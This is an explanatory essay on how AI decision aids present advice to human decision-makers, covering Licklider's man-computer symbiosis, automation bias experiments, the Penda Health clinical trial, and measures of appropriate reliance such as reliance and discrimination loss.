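# How AI systems should present information to the people who decide with them

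## From man-computer symbiosis to AI advisers

A decision aid is a system that gives information or advice to a person who makes the final decision. Examples include cockpit warning systems, programs that estimate a patient's risk of disease, and conversational assistants such as ChatGPT when someone consults them before making a choice. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own towards a goal that a person has set, are also decision aids whenever a person has to approve or correct their work. Since about 1960, engineers and psychologists have researched how such systems should present information, mostly in human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

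Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a recent case from a clinic in Nairobi. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who sees patients on her own much as a nurse practitioner does, examined a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow box then appeared on her computer, advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says that without the alert, the child "would have just gone home."

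The box came from AI Consult, a program that the clinic network Penda Health built on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The program checks the officer's notes in the background and returns one of three signals: a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell that the clinician may open or ignore, or a red pop-up that she must view before continuing (OpenAI, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health*, 2025). In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for an opinion. Few did, because asking interrupted the visit.

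Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the later version in a randomized trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Officers with the tool wrote better notes, and reviewers more often found their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The trial did not show that patients recovered better. Treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of cases with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the difference favoured the tool but could easily have been due to chance.

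As part of the trial, an expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8 per cent of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of these cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel thought the officer's choice about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6 per cent. Officers had the patient in front of them, so some may have had reasons that they did not record in the notes. Even so, they seem not to have acted on a good deal of sound advice.

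The design question is what a person should see, in what form and when, to make the best possible decision with an AI system of a given quality. In *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 recent works on AI decision support and concluded that the gains depend strongly on how outputs, explanations and uncertainty are presented to the user, not just on the model's accuracy. Much of their evidence comes from single-session experiments, so it provides little information about how people use an aid after a year.

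### Licklider's partnership

The idea of people and computers reaching decisions together goes back to the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. The computers he knew solved problems that somebody had already formulated. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) imagined a commander using one to direct a battle. The commander formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and the following week, after the battle is over, receives a 20-foot sheet of numbers that only suggest a tactic worth simulating.

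Licklider wanted a closer partnership in which computers would help people formulate problems as well as solve them. Computers would also help people make decisions and control complex situations as events unfold, without depending rigidly on programs written in advance.

Licklider's evidence that people needed such help was informal. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He searched, calculated, plotted graphs and taught an assistant to plot them. In one case he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, and no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. Converting the data to a comparable form took several hours, after which he needed a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. Licklider admitted that a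 sample of one was inadequate, and the 85 per cent figure is unreliable. The speech example is better evidence, because the six data sets already contained the answer and he spent the hours putting them into a form in which he could see it.

Licklider foresaw a partnership in which people would set the goals, formulate hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely situations that no program had a routine for. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, run them against data, plot the results and do the clerical work between decisions. They would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but only with "a clearly secondary status". This is now the most dated part of his scheme. AI Consult, for example, comments on the diagnosis itself. Users who would once have asked a computer for a graph now receive an opinion and have to decide how much weight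 to give it.

Licklider considered displays and controls the least advanced part of the technology. He proposed a desk surface on which a person and a computer could write and draw for each other, with the computer turning a rough sketch into a precise table or graph. For teams that control several vehicles at once, he proposed a large wall display, supplemented by smaller individual ones. He argued that everyone on the team had to see some of the information, but that other information mattered to only one or two operators, and that putting all of it on a single display would create clutter nobody could interpret.

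Licklider expected people and computers to make the main intellectual advances together for a fairly long time, but he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines might do much military problem solving alone by 1980, which would leave about 15 years to use the partnership. Licklider added that the 15 years might be 10 or 500.

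Researchers still argue over what kind of partner Licklider had in mind. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces a 60-year dispute between Licklider's view of the computer as a colleague and the engineer Douglas Engelbart's 1962 description of it as an instrument for extending a person's abilities. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman takes Engelbart's side today and wants designers to build "supertools" that combine a high degree of automation with a high degree of human control, as a digital camera does. Tong calls Licklider's computer a co-equal partner, which is hard to reconcile with the secondary status Licklider gave it in diagnosis. The choice of metaphor still affects the interface, because a designer who thinks of the computer as a colleague will tend towards conversation, while one who thinks of it as a tool will tend towards visible controls and predictable results.

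### Four stages of automation

Forty years later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work more finely in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They separated four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. To help someone choose an action, a system with a low degree of automation might list options, and one with a higher degree might give a single recommendation, meaning an answer or action that the system proposes, as distinct from the evidence behind it. At a still higher degree, the system acts unless the person stops it in time.

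Current products cover all four stages. OpenAI's Whisper gathers information by turning recorded speech into text. Transpara, a breast-screening program, analyses mammograms by scoring them for signs of cancer, and leaves the decision to the radiologist. AI Consult helps clinicians choose an action. In one visit, the notes showed a low haemoglobin level but listed only tonsillitis as a diagnosis. The program flagged the anaemia and recommended a search for its cause, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carries out actions by editing files and running commands on the user's machine. Clinics may get something similar, since OpenAI mentions an agent that would act in the health record once a clinician confirms.

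The anaemia case also shows that the boundaries are not sharp, because pointing out a neglected blood result is analysis, while recommending a test already proposes an action. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarizes critics' deeper objections to schemes that grade automation by level. Critics say these schemes fix the division of labour in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that the level can change from moment to moment, and that designers need some way to specify what "semi-autonomous" means.

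The scheme is useful mainly when something goes wrong. The National Academies committee concluded that AI that helps people understand a situation is the least likely to make them lose track of events. AI that performs a whole function, from gathering data to acting, is the most likely to, and people then recover poorly when it fails.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. It defines trust as a person's expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help them reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. For a system that gives advice, the most useful measure of reliance is how often a person follows the AI when its answer differs from their own, because agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI.

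Trust influences whether people rely on a system, but so do their workload and self-confidence. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A designer who measures only trust, with a questionnaire, may therefore miss whether people use the system.

Over-reliance means following the AI more often than a rational user with the same information would, and under-reliance means following it less often. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. The red alerts in Kenya look more like a case of under-reliance.

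Automation bias is a narrower idea about how over-reliance arises. It is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information and judgment of it. This leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it, or even when other evidence in plain view contradicts it.

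### An experiment on automation bias

Inattentive people might make such errors even without an aid, so researchers had to compare the same events with and without one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using 80 students and a simple flight simulator. Each student kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched a map for points at which to press a button, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

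There were 100 events. The aid gave the right prompt on 88, stayed silent on 6 and gave a wrong prompt on 6. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the research, lists the averages:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong prompts followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
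| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student resisted all six wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter followed every one. Over the whole session, though, the students with the aid did better than those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it was silent or wrong. In the abstract of the published article, Skitka and colleagues wrote that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

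If the same rates had held with a worse aid, the advantage would have disappeared once the aid failed on about one event in five. This calculation is rough because people might become more careful with an aid that fails so often. It also weights every error equally, although in a real cockpit one missed engine fire could matter more than many well-timed button presses.

The students followed the aid too often even though they underestimated its accuracy. It was right about 94 per cent of the time when it gave a prompt, and their average guess was 82 per cent. Blind faith therefore does not explain the result, which shows the gap between trust and reliance. Errors were associated with a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. The students also did not use the help to free their attention for other work, since their joystick tracking was no better than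 that of the group without an aid.

Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but professional pilots have made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. The pilots said afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a 1998 study of pilots in computerized cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never been there. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

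A reminder on the display made no difference in Skitka's second experiment, in which half of the 144 students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Adding a second crew member didn't help either, nor did telling students during training that they must verify everything. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the 6 wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

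In these experiments the gauges were never wrong, so anyone who followed a prompt that contradicted them was clearly relying on the aid too much. Njeri had no such gauge to check the tool against. It often takes a panel of experts to decide whether a clinician was right to overrule or follow an alert, and you can't tell from a single good or bad outcome whether she relies on the tool too much or too little.

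## Defining good reliance and measuring it

Researchers often judge reliance by single outcomes. Under the usual definition, reliance is appropriate when a person accepts the AI's advice where it is right and rejects it where it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this view in 10 of them. Researchers can apply this definition easily when they know the correct answers, but the person who has to decide doesn't know them.

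Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail. The AI predicts that neither applicant will default, but one does. The usual definition therefore requires the loan officer to accept the advice in one case and reject it in the other, with no way to tell them apart. In their second example, a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI 99.999 per cent of the time. The person should follow the AI when unsure, yet the usual definition counts this as over-reliance on the rare occasion when the AI errs. Fok and Weld would instead judge the person's strategy, and call reliance appropriate if the person follows the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would.

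If a person deciding with an AI knows only her own track record and the AI's, her best strategy is to follow whichever has the better record every time, and she can't expect to beat it. To do better, she needs information about the case in hand. Experienced photographers, for example, use automatic exposure most of the time but override it in snow, where they know it goes wrong.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual definition also leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. This looks like under-reliance, because they would have scored higher by following the AI every time. But when researchers apply the usual definition to the same data, they find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance. A designer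 can't act on both diagnoses, because the first calls for encouraging people to follow the AI and the second for making them more sceptical of it.

### How often people follow the AI, and when

Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the AI from whether she follows it in the right cases. An invented example makes the difference clear. Take 1,000 yes/no cases. The person and the AI are both right in 600, only the AI is right in 200, only the person is right in 100, and neither is right in 100. Alone, the person scores 70 per cent and the AI 80 per cent. They disagree in 300 cases, and in each of these the AI displays either high or low confidence:

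| Disagreements | AI right | Person right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High AI confidence | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Low AI confidence | 50 | 70 | 120 |

The *reliance level* is how often the person follows the AI when they disagree, written as a probability:

γ = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

The *rational baseline* is the best score available to someone who has to follow the same party every time:

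R∅ = max(score of person alone, score of AI alone) = max(0.70, 0.80) = 0.80

The *rational benchmark* is the best score available to someone who can choose afresh in each case. This ideal user sees all the information on display, knows how often each party is right in cases that look like this one, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. If v is the information on display and S is the payoff from an answer, then

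R = E[ max( E[S(person's answer) | v], E[S(AI's answer) | v] ) ]

In the example, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the only useful information is the AI's confidence. At high confidence, the AI is right in 150 of 180 disagreements, so the ideal user follows it. At low confidence, the person is right in 70 of 120 disagreements, so the ideal user keeps her own answer. That gives 600 + 150 + 70 = 820 right answers, or R = 0.82. The ideal user follows the AI in 180 of the 300 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 0.6. Combining the person and the AI can add at most Δ = R − R∅ = 0.02.

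Suppose a person follows the AI in 60 per cent of disagreements but chooses which ones at random. She gets 120 right by following it and 40 by rejecting its answer, for a total of 760 right answers. Her reliance level is exactly appropriate, but she scores 6 percentage points below the ideal user and 4 below the AI alone.

To capture this, Guo and colleagues define one more benchmark, Rᵐ(γ), which is the best score that a rational user could reach if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does. If B is the real person's score, her shortfall has two parts:

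Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

| User | Reliance level | Score (B) | Best score at that level (Rᵐ) | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 1 | 80% | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Follows it only at high confidence | 0.6 | 82% | 82% | 0 | 0 |
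| Follows it in a random 60% of disagreements | 0.6 | 76% | 82% | 0 | 3 |

A discrimination loss of 3 means that the random user lost three times as much as anyone could have gained by combining the two parties. Because both losses have Δ in the denominator, they become very large when there is little to gain, so percentage points are worth reporting beside them.

The two kinds of loss need different remedies. Someone who always follows the AI has to learn that she sometimes shouldn't. The random user needs help telling the cases apart, and telling her that the AI is generally better or worse than she thinks won't help with that. Until she can tell them apart, she would do better to follow the AI more often, because her score is 70 per cent plus 10 points times her reliance level, which peaks at 80 per cent when she always follows it. The "appropriate" reliance level of 0.6 suits only a user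 who can pick the right 60 per cent of cases in which to follow the AI.

The same example shows the contradiction in the usual definition. If a person follows the AI in a random 80 per cent of disagreements, she accepts wrong advice 80 times and rejects right advice 40 times, so over-reliance looks like her main fault. Yet always following the AI would have raised her score from 78 to 80 per cent. Her real problem is discrimination, because she is as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice.

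Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they re-analyzed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They scored higher than both the AI and people working alone. Adding explanations didn't improve their scores further, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The re-analysis showed that people did follow the AI more often than an ideal user would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the gap between them and the ideal user came from following the AI on the wrong questions. An explanation meant to adjust people's general level of trust could therefore have improved their performance only slightly.

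A second re-analysis covers a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87 per cent of the time, while people working alone were right 51 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The rational benchmark was barely above the baseline because people's own answers added almost nothing to the AI's. Almost no display could have made the pair better than the AI alone, and a designer could have calculated this before recruiting participants.

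The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with reviews and exam questions. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the observed cases as if they were the full set of possible cases, which in effect lets the ideal user know the correct answer to each one. In the worked example, this would put the benchmark at 90 per cent instead of 82, since the person, the AI or both were right in 900 cases. Guo and colleagues then grouped similar cases together, which gives a more cautious estimate, and reached the same conclusions. The framework also assumes that the person picks one of two answers, so it doesn't yet cover numerical estimates, where she might settle on a figure between her own and the AI's.

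Discrimination loss shows that people are missing something, but not what they are missing. A follow-up, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), measured how much a rational user could improve on people's decisions by adding one more piece of information. It used data from an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes, and tested seven features such as blur, darkness and a flickering face. Flicker was the feature people used worst and the AI used best. Showing people the AI's prediction closed only part of the gap. For that task, a display that points out the flicker would be worth trying.

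### The two reliance rates

The benchmarks require a model of what a rational user could know. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, offer a simpler measure for which a researcher needs only the person's first answer, the AI's advice, the final answer and the truth. It consists of two rates:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times she was wrong at first and the AI was right

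Relative self-reliance (RSR) = times the person kept her right answer ÷ times she was right at first and the AI was wrong

In the worked example, only the AI is right in 200 cases and only the person is right in 100. The user who always follows the AI switches to its answer in all 200 and keeps her own in none of the 100, so her rates are 1 and 0. The user who follows it only at high confidence has rates of 150/200 = 0.75 and 70/100 = 0.70. The random user has rates of 120/200 = 0.6 and 40/100 = 0.4.

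The two rates have to be read together, because a person can get a perfect RAIR by always switching to the AI's advice and a perfect RSR by never switching. Good reliance means switching more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong. The rates add up to 1 for someone who switches at random, however often she switches, and to 1.45 for the selective user.

This check changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge 16 hotel reviews each, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In the group that saw the advice without explanations, the RAIR was 29.6 per cent and the RSR 71.9 per cent, which add up to 101.5 per cent. People switched to right advice about 30 per cent of the time and to wrong advice about 28 per cent of the time, so they could hardly tell one from the other and mostly stuck to their first answer. The researchers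 instead took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, and the low RAIR as severe under-reliance. In the group that also saw which words had influenced the AI, the RAIR was 38.9 per cent and the RSR 69.5 per cent, so people had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but not much.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyse the same two rates with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people detect something from how readily they say that they have. Here the "hit rate" is the RAIR and the "false alarm rate" is 1 − RSR. If z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

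Discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Bias: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A person's c is positive if she tends to reject advice and negative if she tends to accept it. The selective user in the example has a d′ of about 1.2, and the random user has a d′ of 0.

Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to judging news headlines. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer in 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. Those pooled rates imply that people had only a weak ability to tell right advice from wrong (a d′ of about 0.4) and a clear tendency to reject advice. The AI was right in roughly three out of five disagreements, so on average people would have been more accurate if they had always adopted its answer. But doing so would have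 made them less accurate in some of the tasks, such as judging whether book reviews were positive, where people were slightly more accurate than the AI.

An interface can raise one rate and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that listed influential features with explanations that showed similar examples. Examples raised the RAIR relative to feature lists but lowered the RSR relative to no explanation. People who saw examples may simply have become more willing to switch to the AI's answer, which would have looked like an improvement if only the RAIR had been reported.

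The rates do not give accuracy on their own, because the situations they describe are not equally common. In the worked example,

right answers = 600 + 200 × RAIR + 100 × RSR

so raising the RAIR by 0.1 gains 20 answers and raising the RSR by 0.1 gains only 10. With a weaker AI the weights could be the other way round.

### Accuracy where the AI was right and where it was wrong

A single accuracy score mixes two very different situations. Splitting it by whether the AI was right gives the following for the worked example:

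| User | AI right (800 cases) | AI wrong (200 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without the AI | 75% | 50% | 70% |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Follows it only at high confidence | 94% | 35% | 82% |
| Follows it in a random 60% of disagreements | 90% | 20% | 76% |

Overall, the user who always follows the AI scores only 2 points less than the selective user. But when the AI is wrong, she gets every case wrong, while the selective user gets about a third right. This difference would matter a great deal if the AI's mistakes did serious harm, or if the AI became less accurate after release. Suppose the AI were right in only 60 per cent of cases, and everyone did as well as before both when it was right and when it was wrong. The user who always follows it would score 60 per cent, a person without the AI 65 per cent, and the selective user 70 per cent.

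Every assisted user in the table does worse than the unaided person when the AI is wrong. This also happens in practice. The differences Berger and colleagues report imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. Advice improved accuracy overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

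When the AI is mostly right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their overall score for appropriate reliance, even if they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised this score by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the researchers looked at right and wrong advice separately, they found no sign that explanations helped people tell the two apart. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of trials without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

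Accuracy can also stay the same while people change how much evidence they require before saying yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for measuring this threshold directly, using signal detection theory, because researchers who look only at accuracy and agreement with the AI can miss a change in it. Two interfaces in a screening clinic might lead to the same number of errors, but with more missed tumours under one and more false alarms under the other.

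### Testing an interface

A test needs three arms, all on the same cases: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Researchers often leave out the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons between people with generative AI and people without it, and only 171 included a score for the AI by itself. The random user in the example improves from 70 to 76 per cent with the AI. This is augmentation, meaning that the person with AI does better than the person alone. A designer who tests only those two arms won't notice that the AI alone scores 80. Synergy, which many papers call complementary performance, requires the person with AI to beat the better of the person alone and the AI alone, and only the selective user achieves it. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI's score, people with AI fell short of synergy on average. Adding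 the AI-alone arm takes little extra work, because the designer only has to score the AI's answers on cases already in the test.

Studies that don't measure how accurate people are on their own can miss cases where AI advice makes them less accurate. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the group that saw advice without explanations was right 55.5 per cent of the time before the advice and 53.9 per cent after it. The drop is small and may be due to chance, but it would not be visible without the first figure.

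To calculate the two reliance rates, researchers have to collect each person's own answer before showing the advice, but asking for that answer can change the behaviour they are studying. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found a lower reliance loss among those who answered first than among those who saw the AI's prediction straight away. If the finished product will show its advice immediately, the main test should too, and a separate group should supply the unaided answers. Measuring accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong doesn't require a first answer, so it works with either design.

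The AI in the test should be wrong about as often as it will be in use. Schemmer and colleagues had an AI that was 86 per cent accurate, but they chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, and they gave participants no figure for its performance. This gave them plenty of errors to study, but it also makes their finding of under-reliance hard to interpret. The participants' own first answers were right slightly more often than the AI's, so a participant who had worked out how good its advice was on these reviews would have had no general reason to switch.

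Realistic error rates create a practical problem, because good systems make few errors. If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, a participant who sees 20 cases will meet one mistake on average. Two hundred participants would still supply about 200 encounters with wrong advice, provided that the designer plants known errors among the cases and has a reliable answer for each. Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator worked this way, with 12 planted failures in 100 events. In medicine or aviation the place for planted errors is a simulation or a set of old cases, not live work. A designer who has to use more errors than will occur in practice can correct the overall score afterwards. If p is the share of cases in which the AI will really be right, then

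expected accuracy = p × (accuracy where the AI was right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy where it was wrong)

The correction assumes that people treat an AI that often fails the same way as one that rarely fails. This is doubtful if the test includes outcome feedback, where people learn the correct answer after each decision.

Planted errors should be mistakes that the AI has actually made. Seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review used a simulated AI, which gives the researcher full control but makes it easy to invent mistakes that a real AI would be unlikely to make. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the AI was wrong and one person disagreed with it, a second person working without the AI gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 53 per cent of cases. AI errors evidently tend to fall on cases that people also find hard. If a designer places invented errors at random, many will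 fall on easy cases where anyone would notice them, and the interface will look safer than it is.

Participants need a reason to get the answer right, and the researcher should pay them by the same rule used to grade them. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, illustrate this with an imaginary experiment on booking flights. If a participant books a flight, she gains 50 cents if it is punctual and loses a dollar if it is late. If she turns it down, she loses 50 cents if it is punctual and gains 80 cents if it is late. She therefore earns most on average by refusing any flight with more than about a 36 per cent chance of delay. But if the researcher grades her on accuracy, she will be marked wrong six times out of ten for refusing flights with a 40 per cent chance of delay, even though refusing them earns her more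 on average. Where participants state probabilities, the researcher can avoid this problem with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which penalizes the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. Under a proper scoring rule, people earn most on average by reporting what they believe.

The size of the reward matters too. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each right answer. At that rate, over 20 cases like those in the worked example, a participant who used the AI's confidence would expect to earn about 5 cents more than one who always followed the AI. Many people would reasonably not bother. A designer who saw them ignore the confidence display might conclude that they hadn't understood it.

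Questionnaires about trust are worth including, but they can't replace measuring behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on the AI did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in what they did. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, so a team that tried to maximize questionnaire scores might discourage the checking it wants. Counting how often people agree with the AI, or switch to its answer, is better than asking them, but it doesn't show whether they switched in the right cases.

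The participants should also resemble the eventual users. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on novices, often online workers doing tasks in which they had no expertise or stake. Such experiments can cheaply reveal that a display is confusing, but they are much weaker evidence of how radiologists would use it, because radiologists have information about the case that the AI lacks and are accountable for mistakes.

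### Experiments that leave out what a rational user would need

Even a test with all three arms and fair pay may not show that people rely on AI badly. Hullman and colleagues argue that a researcher can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out a better one from the information in the experiment. She must know the possible outcomes, her choices and how the researcher will score them. She also needs enough information to judge how likely each outcome is, given what is on the screen.

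In one version of a flight-booking experiment, participants lose 50 cents for each wrong decision, whether they book a late flight or refuse a punctual one. The researchers tell them that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and show its prediction and its confidence for each flight. Participants who also see an explanation follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But they don't tell any participants how often flights run late or exactly what the confidence figure refers to.

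The right decision can depend on how often flights run late, which the participant isn't told. Suppose the AI is right about 80 per cent of late flights and 80 per cent of punctual ones, and it predicts a delay. If half of all flights run late, the chance of a delay is 80 per cent and the participant should not book. If only one flight in ten runs late, the chance is 31 per cent and she should book despite the warning, because the AI's false alarms about the many punctual flights outnumber its correct warnings about the few late ones. A participant who ignores the warning may therefore be reasoning correctly from a different guess about the rate.

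Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer and some uncertainty about it, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best response, and 3 of those did so in only some conditions. Another 4 described their procedure too vaguely to judge. Only 7 of the 39 graded participants by the same rule that determined their pay. Researchers may have become more careful since, but many of the standard findings about over-reliance date from those years.

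Despite this criticism, an experiment that randomly assigns people to two displays can still show that one display causes more accurate decisions, and a designer can act on that. But it doesn't show that the group with the other display was biased or irrational, because its members may have been solving a different problem from the one the researcher had in mind. Claims about automation bias therefore need to be checked study by study. Skitka and colleagues' simulator study found clear evidence of bias when students followed prompts that contradicted the gauges. The events students missed when the aid gave no prompt are weaker evidence, because how closely they should have watched the gauges depended on how often the aid failed, and they had to guess that.

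Researchers who do supply the missing information can examine where participants go wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four errors. Participants may start with mistaken beliefs about how common the outcomes are, misread the display, fail to update their beliefs correctly after reading it, or choose badly given their updated beliefs. A clearer chart would help someone who misreads the display, but not someone who reads it correctly and then ignores the consequences of a false alarm. Participants may also misunderstand the instructions, which can look like any of these errors.

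Hullman and colleagues maintain that experiments should give participants the base rates, even though real decision-makers seldom receive them. A doctor, for example, has no sheet of base rates, and she draws on years of experience that no experimenter could write down. But leaving the rates out doesn't make an experiment realistic, they argue, because participants then score well only if their prior beliefs happen to match the researcher's data. If the researcher also wants to study expertise, participants can give their own prediction before they see the AI's. The benchmark is then the best possible choice between the two predictions, as in the framework of Guo and colleagues.

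## Deciding which cases need a person, an AI or both

Before designing a screen, a designer has to decide which cases to give to a person, which to an AI, and which to both. If one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, no display can make the pair do better on average than that party alone. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) prove this in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, assuming that on each kind of case, the error of a person using an AI lies between her own error and the AI's. If the AI's error is never higher than hers, the pair can at best match the AI on each kind of case, and therefore on average.

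This assumption suits tasks in which the person picks one of two answers, but it can fail for numerical estimates. If she guesses 10 too high and the AI guesses 10 too low, the average of their guesses is correct.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether the two are worth combining. Donahue and colleagues imagine doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the AI by 0.5. Half the records are of type A, where the doctor gives the AI three-quarters of the weight, and half are of type B, where she gives it one quarter. The table shows the average errors in two versions of the example:

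| | Doctor | AI | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, type A | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Version 1, type B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| **Version 1, average** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Version 2, type A | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Version 2, type B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| **Version 2, average** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor uses the AI in the same way in both versions, but the pair beats the AI only in version 2, where their strengths differ more. Even in version 2, the error on type B records rises from 0.35 to 0.46 when the doctor uses the AI. If those records came mostly from one group of patients, that group would be worse off. Donahue and colleagues show that, under their assumption, a pair with synergy can't also improve on the unaided person for every kind of case.

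### How often pairs beat both parties

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It converts each result to Hedges' g because the experiments scored performance in different units. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (spread) of individual scores. If scores follow a normal curve, a g of 0.5 means that the average person with AI does better than about 69 per cent of people without it.

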